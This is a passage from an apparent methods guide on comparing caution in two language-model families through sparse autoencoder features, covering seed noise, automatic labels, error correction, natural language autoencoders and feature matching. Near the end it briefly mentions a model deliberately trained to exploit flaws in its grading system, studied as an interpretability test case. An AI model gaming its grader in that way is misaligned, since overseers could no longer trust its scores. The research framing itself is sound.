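The average cosine also doesn't show how similarity varies across features. It is 0.7 if every feature has a cosine of 0.7, but also if half have 1.0 and half have 0.4, so it helps to report the shared fraction as well. It also helps to compare the average with a random reference. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of neural networks that solve physics equations, reports the average matched cosine alongside the value for two random dictionaries of the same size. For 32,768 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the mean maximum cosine would be about 0.15, so a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

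### How much changes with the seed

Paulo and Belrose trained their main dictionaries, each with 32,768 features, on the output of one feedforward block in Pythia 160M, a small model. A feedforward block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The dictionaries learned from the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights, yet two of them shared just 42 percent of their features. For a feedforward block in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, the shared fraction was 30 percent. If P's caution features were shared at that 30 percent rate, about 250 of the 360 would have no counterpart in P's second dictionary.

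They also trained dictionaries on GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small model, and compared three training objectives. TopK dictionaries agreed less with one another than ordinary ReLU dictionaries or a variant called Gated, both of which are trained with a penalty on the size of the scores. Agreement also fell as dictionaries became wider or had more active features per token, and rose with longer training.

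Training more dictionaries doesn't produce a complete list of features. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted when it would fire with 87 percent accuracy. Its assigned partner in another dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to single characters inside longer words. A caution feature could likewise be real and easy to label but missing from Q's dictionary because of the seed.

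Other studies give higher figures. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a basic requirement, and report an average matched similarity of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language models. This figure averages close matches with poor ones, so it doesn't mean that the dictionaries share 80 percent of their features. The shared fraction varies with the model, the dictionary width, the training objective and the matching rule, so researchers have to measure the noise floor with their own settings rather than take it from the literature.

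The shared fraction also depends on the amount of training text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on less text with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. They included a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the total number of active features across many tokens instead of the number for each token. Its shared fraction was 2 percent after 5 million tokens, 17 percent after 25 million and 29 percent after 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference's with far less text than the features needed, so two dictionaries can have nearly the same reconstruction error but few features in common.

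Ghosh and colleagues also show that a feature may not closely match its partner. After 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder agreed on the partner for 67 percent of features, but only 2 percent passed the threshold of 0.7. In another Gemma dictionary, a feature for medical topics had an agreed partner that responded to mathematical expressions and code. In two of their three published examples, both partners have the same position in their dictionaries, which suggests that the runs began from the same weights. Independent runs might agree even less.

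### The most important features may be the least reproducible

Researchers often list the features whose removal most harms a model's predictions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* shows that such lists can be especially unreliable. Only 6 percent of the top 50 features in dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B reappeared with another seed, compared with 56 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 87 percent for Gemma 2 2B. Comparing the top features of Qwen and Gemma would therefore mean comparing a list that changes almost entirely with the seed to one that is fairly stable.

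The problem comes from a few extremely large activation values in some models, which place most of the variance along a single direction. TopK dictionaries can rebuild this direction from many different combinations of features, and each training seed produces a different combination. The features involved make up about 1 percent of the dictionary, but in Qwen they account for most of the features at the top of the list.

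These large numbers also inflate the usual measure of reconstruction. The Qwen dictionaries explained 99.96 percent of the variance overall but failed to explain 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. P and Q may therefore score equally even if they cover everything else very differently. Leaving out the first token of each text reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama, but in Qwen it stays at 99.7 percent, so this cleaning step doesn't make the two families comparable.

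Researchers can make lists of top features more reliable by removing the dominant direction before training the dictionary and adding it back to the output afterward. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that reappeared with another seed from between 4 and 39.5 percent to between 73 and 99.5 percent. Across whole dictionaries, though, the proportion of shared features remained between 44 and 68 percent, so the method does not remove the general noise floor.

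### Stable and unstable features

A single pair of dictionaries shows how many features recur, but not whether the same ones would recur in a third. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They took one dictionary as an anchor and, for each of its features, calculated

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{X_i}{95}$$

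where $X_i$ is the number of other dictionaries with a feature whose decoder cosine is at least 0.7. The average of $\hat{p}_i$ was about 0.75. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps because the dictionaries were narrower and the rule ignored the encoder. About 52 percent of features were stable, which meant that they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent.

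Unstable features mostly responded to the surface form of the text. The word "substring" occurred in 39 percent of their labels and 11 percent of the labels for stable features, while "phrase" occurred in 4 percent of unstable labels and 32 percent of stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 percent of a test set into stable and unstable features. Typical unstable features responded to fragments such as "Tro" at the start of a word. The stable features included one for words of uncertainty such as "potential" and "possible", which is encouraging for using features to count hedges.

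The stable features also mattered more for reconstruction and prediction. They fired on an average of 0.44 percent of tokens, against 0.18 percent for unstable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable features for every stable one, and removing the stable features still did much more damage. This fits with the Qwen result, because the unreproducible features there are a small group at the very top of the list. In the same study of massive activations, importance and reproducibility were weakly positively correlated across whole dictionaries.

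A control experiment repeated the exercise on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The fraction of stable features collapsed, leaving mostly unstable ones, though automatic labels for these could still score well. A seed test can therefore expose a meaningless dictionary when label scores would not. It doesn't test whether a stable feature has the right label, or whether the same flaw in training produced the same blended feature every time.

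### The same space, divided differently

A feature that fails to reappear doesn't mean that the second dictionary lacks the information. The directions of a group of features span a subspace, which is the set of all patterns that the features can form together. Two dictionaries can cover the same subspace with different features, as in this invented case with three dimensions:

| Dictionary | Feature directions | Scores for the activation (4, 4, 1) |
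|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 4, 4, 1 |
| Second | ⅓(2, −1, 2), ⅓(2, 2, −1), ⅓(−1, 2, 2) | 2, 5, 2 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly. No feature in one has a cosine similarity above two thirds with any feature in the other, so their shared fraction is zero. If only features scoring above 3 count as active, the same activation in the same model has two active features in the first dictionary and one in the second.

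Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability is of this kind. They found that the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features described other dictionaries' unstable features nearly as well as that dictionary's own. They also built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a two-dimensional subspace. Features outside the subspace reappeared in almost every run, but those inside it did so only about a quarter of the time, even though the dictionaries recovered much the same region.

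*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric reason why two dictionaries of the same model can differ. Some concepts may form a continuous curve or surface, which a dictionary can capture with a compact group of features or cover with many features that each respond to one small part. Confidence, for instance, might run smoothly from "certainly" through "probably" to "possibly", and one dictionary could divide that range into three features and another into seven.

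This defense of dictionaries has merit, but the evidence is less specific than it may sound. The unstable features in GPT-2 effectively covered around 60 percent of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would already capture about 60 percent of the variance. Applying the defense to caution would require measuring how much of the second dictionary's group of caution features lies in the space spanned by the first's, and comparing the result with that for a random group of features of the same size.

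If the caution features do cover the same space, some statistics are much safer than others. The number of labels depends directly on how the dictionary divides that space, as does the firing rate of any single feature, while the rate at which any caution feature fires is less sensitive. The group's combined contribution to the reconstruction is safer still. This is the sum of each feature's score times its direction:

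$$g = \sum_{i \in C} z_i\, d_i$$

where $C$ is the set of caution features. In the invented three-dimensional case, $g$ is (4, 4, 1) for both dictionaries. Like total activation, its length is best compared within one model.

Even these group statistics remain comparable only if the labels select the whole group in each dictionary, and part of the caution region may lie in a feature with another label, such as "politeness". A linear probe avoids dividing the region into features, but it needs labeled examples and finds only what the researcher looks for.

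### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

The easiest way to get more stable features is to choose a different training objective, but it often costs some reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, with similar numbers of active features per token:

| Objective | Active features per token | Unstable features | Stable features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
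| TopK | 64 | 9.8% | 52.2% | 89.2% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 3.4% | 62.0% | 88.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK (several values of $k$ at once) | 64 | 2.8% | 71.6% | 87.6% |
| ReLU with a penalty on scores | 62 | 0.3% | 81.0% | 83.3% |

In the TopK dictionaries, longer training reduced the unstable share until it leveled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) takes another approach, adding a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK dictionaries for Pythia 70M. The shared fraction among usable features rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. But the penalty also eliminated about nine tenths of the dictionary, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 features in one case. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from a better effective width, but they didn't test this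 by training an ordinary dictionary of that size. If the penalty removed different proportions of P's and Q's dictionaries, it would stabilize the features but create a new difference in the counts.

Steering success roughly doubled in their experiment, from 6.3 to 13.0 percent of trials. That comparison includes only features for which the labeling model gave a valid explanation. All 300 features sampled from the ordinary dictionary met this condition, but only 185 of the 300 sampled from the penalized one did.

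In an ordinary dictionary, a feature's encoder direction $e_i$ can drift away from its decoder direction $d_i$. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) keeps the dictionary's size but requires $e_i \cdot d_i = 1$ for every feature throughout training. For Gemma 2 2B dictionaries with 65,000 features, the average similarity between seeds was higher than with ordinary training at every stage. The paper plots this average but doesn't report the fraction of features shared between seeds, so it is hard to say how much the method lowers the noise floor. The method also improved reconstruction in most tests, and in dictionaries with 4,096 features it cut the share of features that never fire from about 20 percent to nearly zero.

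Some apparent remedies work only because the seeds aren't independent. The reported stability of archetypal dictionaries, which tie each feature to typical points in the data, came from shared starting points. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung started an ordinary TopK dictionary from the same data points in every run, without the archetypal constraint. For Pythia 160M, the distance between runs fell from 0.200 with random starts to 0.112, lower than the 0.170 of the full archetypal method.

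Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind used one random seed for the whole *Gemma Scope* collection, so those public dictionaries may agree partly because of their common start. Measuring the noise floor properly requires new starting weights for every run, and preferably a new order of training text. The two main seed studies did not vary the order, so they measure only part of the variation that fully repeating the training would produce.

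Researchers can also make use of the noise by pooling features from several seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the pool, kept the 16,384 features that recurred most often and trained the resulting dictionary briefly on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features, but it did slightly worse on two tests that involve removing features. This seems the most practical remedy for comparing P and Q, since researchers have to train several dictionaries anyway. However, keeping only recurring features could discard a theme that one model represents through many unstable features.

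### Using the model's own neurons

Another option is to use the model's neurons, the hidden units in its feedforward blocks, instead of a dictionary. Neurons are part of the finished model, so two researchers who download the same Qwen model get the same neurons. Interpretability researchers turned to dictionaries because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things.

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that this impression was largely mistaken. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. A neuron can take positive or negative values, and preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90 percent of these sides, counted separately, have one main job and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. The essay acknowledges that these numbers depend on how broadly one defines a job and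 how many weak activations one includes.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides stronger evidence. It reports that removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations among the expert neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialized blocks called experts, raised prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. A model given short descriptions of the neurons could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because it doesn't require distinguishing a cautious passage from a merely polite one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) independently found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders.

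*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that the result depends on the texts used and calls for tests on malicious prompts, gibberish and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt. The malicious prompts matter most for a study of dispositions, since differences in caution are likely to appear there.

Using neurons instead of dictionary features would remove the noise from the dictionary's random seed, so there would be no need to train ten dictionaries per model. But labels could still be wrong, and features would still be hard to match between families, because nothing links a caution neuron in Llama to one in Qwen. The number of neurons a model uses also varies widely. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than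 2.9 percent. The number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest, but only from 121,000 to 170,000 between the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter models of IBM's Granite family. If P used more caution neurons per token than Q, that might be because P uses more neurons for everything.

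## Labeling the features and checking the labels

Researchers still have to find which dictionary features or neurons concern caution. With 32,768 features in each dictionary, they have to rely on automatic labels. If the labels work better for P than for Q, that could explain the difference between the invented counts of 360 and 240 caution features, even if the models are equally cautious.

### How a feature gets its label

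The labeling model works from the passages on which a feature is most active. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares two widely used ways of presenting these passages. One gives the model the top five passages as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation on a scale up to 10. The other gives it the top 20 passages as ordinary text with the activating tokens marked.

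Both versions use only the strongest activations, so the label may not fit the weaker ones, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. If one of P's features fires strongly on "ask your doctor before taking this" and weakly on any mention of medicine, its label will probably be "medical warnings", although most of the tokens it fires on have nothing to do with warnings. Also showing the labeling model some passages with middling and weak activations could prevent this mistake.

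### How researchers score a label

Researchers can test a feature's label by checking how well it predicts when the feature fires on passages that the labeling model hasn't seen. The last four scores in this table come from FADE, a 2025 framework.

| Score | Test |
|---|---|
| Simulation | A model predicts the feature's activation on every token from the label alone. The score is the correlation with the real activations. |
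| Detection | A model decides which passages fit the label. The score is its accuracy at separating passages that activate the feature from random ones. |
| Fuzzing | The same as detection, but the model judges the activating tokens instead of whole passages. |
| Clarity | A model writes new passages to fit the label. The score rises if they activate the feature more than random passages do. |
| Responsiveness | A model decides which passages fit the label. The score rises if those passages activate the feature more than the others do. |
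| Purity | This uses the same decisions as responsiveness. The score falls if the feature also responds strongly to passages that don't fit. |
| Faithfulness | The studied model continues random texts with the feature turned up or removed. The score rises if the label fits the continuations better when the feature is turned up. |

Clarity has a scale on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect separation:

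$$\text{clarity} = 2A - 1$$

where $A$ is the probability that a passage written to fit the label activates the feature more than a random passage does. A clarity of 0.9 therefore means that the written passage wins 95 percent of the time.

The medicine feature shows why one score isn't enough. Any passage written to fit "medical warnings" will mention medicine and activate the feature, so clarity will be close to 1. But suppose only 20 percent of the passages that activate the feature contain a warning, compared with 1 percent of random passages. A perfect judge would accept 20 percent of the activating passages and reject 99 percent of the random ones. Detection averages these two rates to get 59.5 percent, while guessing would get 50. Clarity tends to favor labels that are too narrow, while detection and responsiveness tend to favor labels that are too broad, so anyone counting caution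 features needs a score of each kind.

### What has to be the same for every model

Labels vary even for a single feature. Boggust and colleagues took five features from each layer of GPT-2 and labeled each one five times, using different random samples of the passages that activate it. The labels were identical 12.2 percent of the time when the method used the list of tokens, and never when it used the marked passages. Different wording is harmless if the meaning stays the same, so for P and Q, researchers need to measure how often relabeling moves a feature into or out of the caution group.

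A difference in procedure can be worse than this random variation, because it can push all of one model's labels in the same direction. Researchers should therefore use the same settings for P and Q at every stage:

- the collection of texts, including its languages and its size
- the number of passages shown for each feature, how strong their activations are, and how they appear in the prompt
- the labeling model, its instructions, and the number of attempts per feature
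- the scoring model, the random passages, and the pass mark
- the model and instructions that sort finished labels into themes

It also helps to mix the features of P and Q in random order and hide which model each one comes from.

Labels downloaded from public collections often fail the first condition. Boggust and colleagues got their passages from Neuronpedia, an online directory of features, which supplied web pages for GPT-2 but passages from the Pile, a more varied dataset, for Gemma 2. A feature for warnings could get the label "software licenses" from one dataset and "weather alerts" from the other.

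### Good scores without a learned concept

A high label score doesn't show that the model has learned the concept in the label, since even features from the GPT-2 with random weights in the seed study could score well. A network with random weights turns the same word into similar activations each time, so a feature can respond reliably to "however" and be labeled accurately even though the network has learned nothing about language.

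As a control, researchers can randomize P's weights, train a dictionary on the randomized copy, label its features in the usual way and count the caution labels. If the copy has 150 caution labels and P has 360, a good part of P's count may come from features that detect single words.

### The same meaning in another language

A label can also be accurate for the passages that produced it but fail on others with the same meaning. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other, so a passage can change alphabet while its wording and meaning stay the same.

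The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with reworded versions that native speakers checked. Karne ran them through Gemma 3 27B and selected features that fired at the end of both the English original and the reworded Russian version. These features seemed to follow the meaning of a sentence, and their labels described its content. Karne then measured how often they failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence:

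| Layer | English, reworded | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average rate for Latin and Cyrillic Serbian is 30.1 percent, about four times the English rate. At layer 16, it is only 1.4 times the English rate. One feature labeled "political leaders" fired on a sentence about the Chinese president Hu in English, Russian and Latin Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Two labeling models gave nearly the same results, which suggests that the problem comes from the features and not from one labeler's wording.

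The fourfold figure is an upper bound. Karne chose features that had already fired on the English original, which made them more likely to fire on a rewording of it. A related feature may also have fired in place of the missing one, in which case the model still represented the meaning. The first problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two alphabets, where the features missed Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as the other alphabet. Karne tested labels only for Gemma models, so the size of the effect in Llama or Qwen is unknown.

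The features of P and Q may each work best in the languages that the model's developer used most in training. At layer 53, features like Karne's would catch about 93 of 100 sentences in reworded English and about 65 of 100 in Cyrillic Serbian. If a researcher labels features from English texts and then studies answers in several languages, an equally cautious model could get a lower count just because its features cover those languages less well. The comparison should begin with one language, and researchers should check how much the features miss in each language they add.

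### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Labels usually come from the text that activates a feature, so they may describe the feature's effects badly. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) give FADE scores for separate dictionaries of four small base models, and for one dictionary that the models share. They kept only labels with a clarity of at least 0.9. In the separate dictionaries, the average faithfulness of these labels was between 0.32 and 0.41. In the shared dictionary, it was 0.28 with one label per feature.

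The shared dictionary allows a direct comparison of one feature across several models. Labels that scored high on clarity, responsiveness or purity in one model usually did so in the others too, with correlations of about 0.9. The correlations for faithfulness were lower, between 0.37 and 0.46. So the same feature can respond to warnings in both P and Q but affect their answers differently. In the steering tests by Ognev and colleagues, features that detect particular words never changed the output in the expected direction.

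A labeling model could also look at the words a feature makes more likely. That would help separate features for recognizing warnings from features for writing them, but confirming the distinction would still require a steering test.

### When one model has more usable labels

In the same study, few labels were clear in any of the four models' dictionaries. Under one labeling procedure, the share of sampled labels that reached a clarity of 0.9 was 4.1 percent for OLMo-2, 7.4 percent for Qwen3, 9.4 percent for Llama 3.2 and 10.2 percent for Gemma 3. The evaluation sampled 100 features, so the gap between OLMo-2 and Gemma 3 is probably about 4 features against 10. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so these figures shouldn't be used to rank the models. The low share across all four is better established.

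Suppose models P and Q each have 1,000 features that concern caution, but P's labels pass as often as Gemma's and Q's as often as OLMo's. A researcher who keeps only the clear labels will find 102 caution features in P and 41 in Q, so P will appear to have two and a half times as many. The same ratio will appear for recklessness, humor and cooking if those features are also equally common in both models. Researchers can check for this by counting labels for the opposite trait and for a few neutral subjects. If P leads by a similar factor on all of them, the likely cause is label coverage.

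Dividing by the total number of clear labels removes the gap in this example. P would have 102 caution labels among 3,342 clear ones and Q would have 41 among 1,343, which is 3.1 percent for both. But this works only if caution features are as easy to label as the other features in the same dictionary, and they may well be harder. Ognev and colleagues searched the shared dictionary for 13 kinds of concept that earlier studies had reported, using eight matched pairs of texts for each. Most candidate features failed, often because the passages that activated them most strongly were about a related topic rather than the concept itself. A search for caution might similarly turn up features for medicine or accidents.

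Features are also more likely to get a passing label when more labels are tried. With one label per feature, 10.6 percent of the features in the shared dictionary had a label that passed. With four labels per feature, one based on each model's activations, 21.7 percent did. A researcher who writes new labels for P's unclear features but not for Q's could create a twofold difference between them without noticing.

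### Scoring labels for personality

Researchers can keep all the labels, including unclear ones, and have a model decide which concern a trait. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, which argues that models trained to reason step by step, such as DeepSeek-R1, simulate a debate between several points of view. For part of the evidence, they used a dictionary of 32,768 features for a small Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1. A Gemini model scored each label's text from 0 to 100 for how closely it related to personality or to expertise in some field. They counted features scoring above 50 as related.

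By this rule, 5,455 features (17 percent of the dictionary) concern personality and 15,436 (47 percent) concern expertise. Kim and colleagues then steered a feature for expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", while the model solved arithmetic puzzles. With the feature turned up, about 316 more personality features and 391 more expertise features became active per solution, after adjusting for text length and the particular puzzle.

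The Gemini scores measure how closely a label's wording relates to personality, not whether the model has the trait. The personality features include ones for "informal expressions of confusion or frustration" and for emotional or sensational themes in stories. The first may well reflect how the model writes when it gets stuck, but the second could fire just as easily when the model summarizes a tabloid article. A category that includes 47 percent of a dictionary is too broad to be much evidence about any one kind of expertise.

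Kim and colleagues compared some of their Gemini judgments with human ratings and with transcripts of real debates. Those checks covered judgments of reasoning text and conversation, which is a different task from sorting short labels. For a trait like caution, people should sort a few hundred labels from each model while looking at the activating passages, and compare their decisions with the sorting model's. The researchers should also repeat the count with other cutoffs, such as 30 and 70.

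The steering experiment uses the same dictionary and labels with and without steering, so a wrongly labeled feature affects both sides of the comparison. A comparison of P and Q lacks this advantage because two model families have different dictionaries, and often different labelers too. GPT-4o mini wrote the Neuronpedia labels that Kim and colleagues used, whereas Gemini Flash Lite is the site's default labeler for the Gemma 3 dictionaries that Karne tested.

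### Correcting a count for wrong labels

If researchers know how often the labels are wrong, they can correct the counts. Let $\pi$ be the true share of caution features in a dictionary. The sensitivity $s$ is the share of true caution features that get a caution label, and the false-positive rate $f$ is the share of all other features that get one by mistake. The observed share $o$ is then

$$o = s\,\pi + f\,(1 - \pi)$$

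and solving for the true share gives

$$\pi = \frac{o - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose that the labels catch 60 percent of the true caution features in both models, but that the false-positive rate is 0.5 percent for P and 0.1 percent for Q:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a caution label | 360 | 240 |
| Observed share | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Correct caution labels | 198 | 208 |
| Wrong caution labels | 162 | 32 |
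| Corrected share | 1.01% | 1.06% |
| Corrected number of caution features | 330 | 346 |

After the correction, Q is slightly ahead. (The corrected shares are calculated from the unrounded observed shares.) A false-positive rate of half a percent, applied to more than 32,000 features unrelated to caution, produces almost half of P's caution labels.

The new order is no more secure than the old one. If P's false-positive rate were 0.4 percent instead of 0.5, its corrected share would be 1.17 percent and P would lead again. People would have to read about 20,000 randomly chosen features to tell these two rates apart. Reading all 600 features with a caution label is much less work and directly gives the numbers of correct ones, 198 and 208. Dividing each number by the sensitivity gives the corrected count.

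Sensitivity is harder to measure because the missed features have no caution label to find them by. Researchers can look for caution features by comparing feature activity on careful and careless versions of the same answer, then count how many of the features they find have the label. If they find 100 true caution features and 60 have the label, the estimated sensitivity is 60 percent, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. A sensitivity of 65 percent for Q, which is within that margin, would lower Q's corrected count to about 320 and put P ahead again if P's sensitivity stayed at 60 percent. In this example, researchers therefore can't tell which dictionary has more caution features.

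The same formula works for firing rates, with tokens in place of features. Earlier, P's caution features fired on 4 percent of the tokens in its answers and Q's on 2 percent, and their background rates on neutral text were 0.9 and 0.6 percent. If the features catch 60 percent of the truly cautious tokens in both models, the corrected rates are

$$\frac{4 - 0.9}{60 - 0.9} \approx 5.2\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2 - 0.6}{60 - 0.6} \approx 2.4\%$$

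P stays ahead this time, and would unless Q's features caught fewer than about 27 percent of Q's cautious tokens. A comparison of firing rates can still be right despite label errors that make the counts useless. Researchers still have to measure the errors on the kind of answers they compare, because one wrongly labeled feature that fires often can add more to a firing rate than a hundred that rarely fire.

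### Labels in a fixed format

Some of these errors come from free-form wording. One GPT-2 feature that Boggust and colleagues examined fires on variants of "expected to". Its free-form label adds that the phrase often indicates anticipation or prediction of future events, which a sorting model might easily mistake for a sign of caution. Boggust and colleagues replace such sentences with labels written in a small formal language. A *symbol* stands for an exact string, a *lexeme* for all forms of a word, and a *field* for a category of meaning such as colors. The feature's new label is the lexeme "expect" followed by the symbol "to".

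These structured labels scored about as well as ordinary ones overall. They were also more repeatable: when the labeling model was given new samples of passages, it produced an identical label 33.6 percent of the time. In one test, 24 AI experts read labels and wrote phrases that should or shouldn't activate the features. For 9 of 12 features, they did at least as well with the structured label as with the ordinary one.

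Structured labels help in comparing P and Q mainly because researchers can write down a rule for what counts. For example, the rule could accept a field for warnings and reject a symbol for "however". But the labels can be too short to be accurate. A feature for famous musicians got the field "musician", which wrongly suggests that it fires on the word "guitarist". Features with several unrelated meanings got long, incoherent labels. Structured labels also come from the same activating passages as ordinary ones, so they miss the same information about other languages and about what the feature does.

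### Describing activations without a dictionary

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do away with the dictionary altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and the second, which contains only the earlier layers, tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training reduces the average squared distance

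$$\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

where $V$ is the copy that writes and $R$ is the copy that rebuilds. If a description leaves out something important about the activation, the second copy can't restore it.

Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first train them on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The pair then explains 30 to 40 percent of the variance, and further training raises this to 60 to 80 percent. Each activation gets a few short paragraphs of description, which can mention things that no single feature covers. In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers into English.

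There are no features to label here, so there is no coverage gap like the one between OLMo-2 and Gemma 3. But the descriptions often contain false statements about the text. Their broad themes are more reliable than their details, and a statement that recurs at several neighboring tokens is more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions mainly for themes and check the ideas they get by other methods.

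Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a truthful description, either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment with Qwen2.5 7B in which the initial summaries contained only implausible statements. The finished autoencoder rebuilt activations nearly as well as one with a normal start, even though 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible. The second copy had evidently learned to extract the information it needed from these statements. So if the initial summaries describe assistants as careful, the word "careful" may remain in the descriptions because it is useful as a code.

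Comparing two families this way brings back much of the original problem. P's descriptions come from a copy of P and Q's from a copy of Q, so a model that tends to hedge might also describe its activations in hedged language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built autoencoders for three Claude models and say that differences between the models make the results hard to compare. The choice of layer can also change the descriptions. When they studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its grading system, descriptions from an autoencoder just before the middle layer mentioned that system, but descriptions from one two thirds of the way up did not.

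They recommend using the descriptions for relative comparisons, such as whether a model seems more aware of being tested in one situation than in another. To compare caution in P and Q, researchers could have the same grader read each model's descriptions from risky and harmless requests, then compare the difference within P to the difference within Q. Counting how often each model's descriptions contain the word "cautious" would be no more reliable than counting labels.

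## Matching features between separately trained dictionaries

Comparing the firing rates of P's and Q's caution features makes sense only if the features correspond. Researchers therefore need to match each feature of P with the feature of Q that responds to the same text, which they can do by comparing when the features fire. Matching by direction, as in the seed studies, doesn't work here because the two models' activations have no common coordinates.

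### Correlation matching

Researchers run the same text through both models and record every feature's activation on every token. If P and Q split the text differently, the tokens must be aligned first. Ognev and colleagues do this with a program that compares the token sequences. If one model has "1989" as a single token and another has "198" and "9", the program extends the shorter stretch until both cover the same text, then keeps each model's activation at the last token of its stretch. On educational web pages processed by four model families, 93 percent of the matched stretches were a single token in every model, and the number of aligned positions was more than 90 percent of each model's token count. The few failures came from very long numbers and from scripts such as Khmer.

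The next step is to correlate every feature of P with every feature of Q and keep the best match. For feature $i$ of P, the maximum pairwise correlation is

$$\rho_i^{P \to Q} = \max_j \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(v_i^P - \mu_i^P)(v_j^Q - \mu_j^Q)\big]}{\sigma_i^P\,\sigma_j^Q}$$

where $v_i^P$ is the feature's activation across the aligned tokens, $\mu_i^P$ is its mean and $\sigma_i^P$ its standard deviation. The value is 1 if the two features rise and fall together perfectly, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The units cancel out, so it doesn't matter if one feature peaks at 341 and the other at 1.04. The result can depend on the direction of the search, because the best partner for P's warning feature may itself have a better partner elsewhere in P.

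A best match always exists, even among unrelated features, so the correlation needs a baseline. Researchers can shuffle the tokens on Q's side, which preserves how often each feature fires but breaks the link with P, and then search for the best match again. With 10,000 tokens, the best of 32,768 candidates would reach a correlation of about 0.04 if their activations were random noise. But chance correlations can be much higher because feature activations are mostly zeros. If one of P's features fires on a single token in the sample and one of Q's happens to fire only there, their correlation is 1. Ognev and colleagues therefore considered only features that fired at least ten times.

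The shuffled search has to be as wide as the real one. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show why for studies that compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best score. For Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, that means 832 comparisons, and the best score from unrelated data rises with the number of comparisons. Their correction repeats the entire search on $K$ shuffled copies of the data and calculates

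$$p = \frac{1 + b}{K + 1}$$

where $b$ is the number of copies that score at least as high as the real data. With 99 copies, the smallest possible value is 0.01.

It is easy to choose a baseline that doesn't test whether features match by chance. *Linguistic Universals* (Zhou and Salhan, 2025) proposes to match features between models trained on different languages, using translated sentences instead of tokens because the models have no common vocabulary. One of its proposed baselines shuffles the sentences, which properly tests for chance matches. Another reorders one model's features before the search, which doesn't, because the search would find the same pairs in their new positions.

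### What the universality studies found

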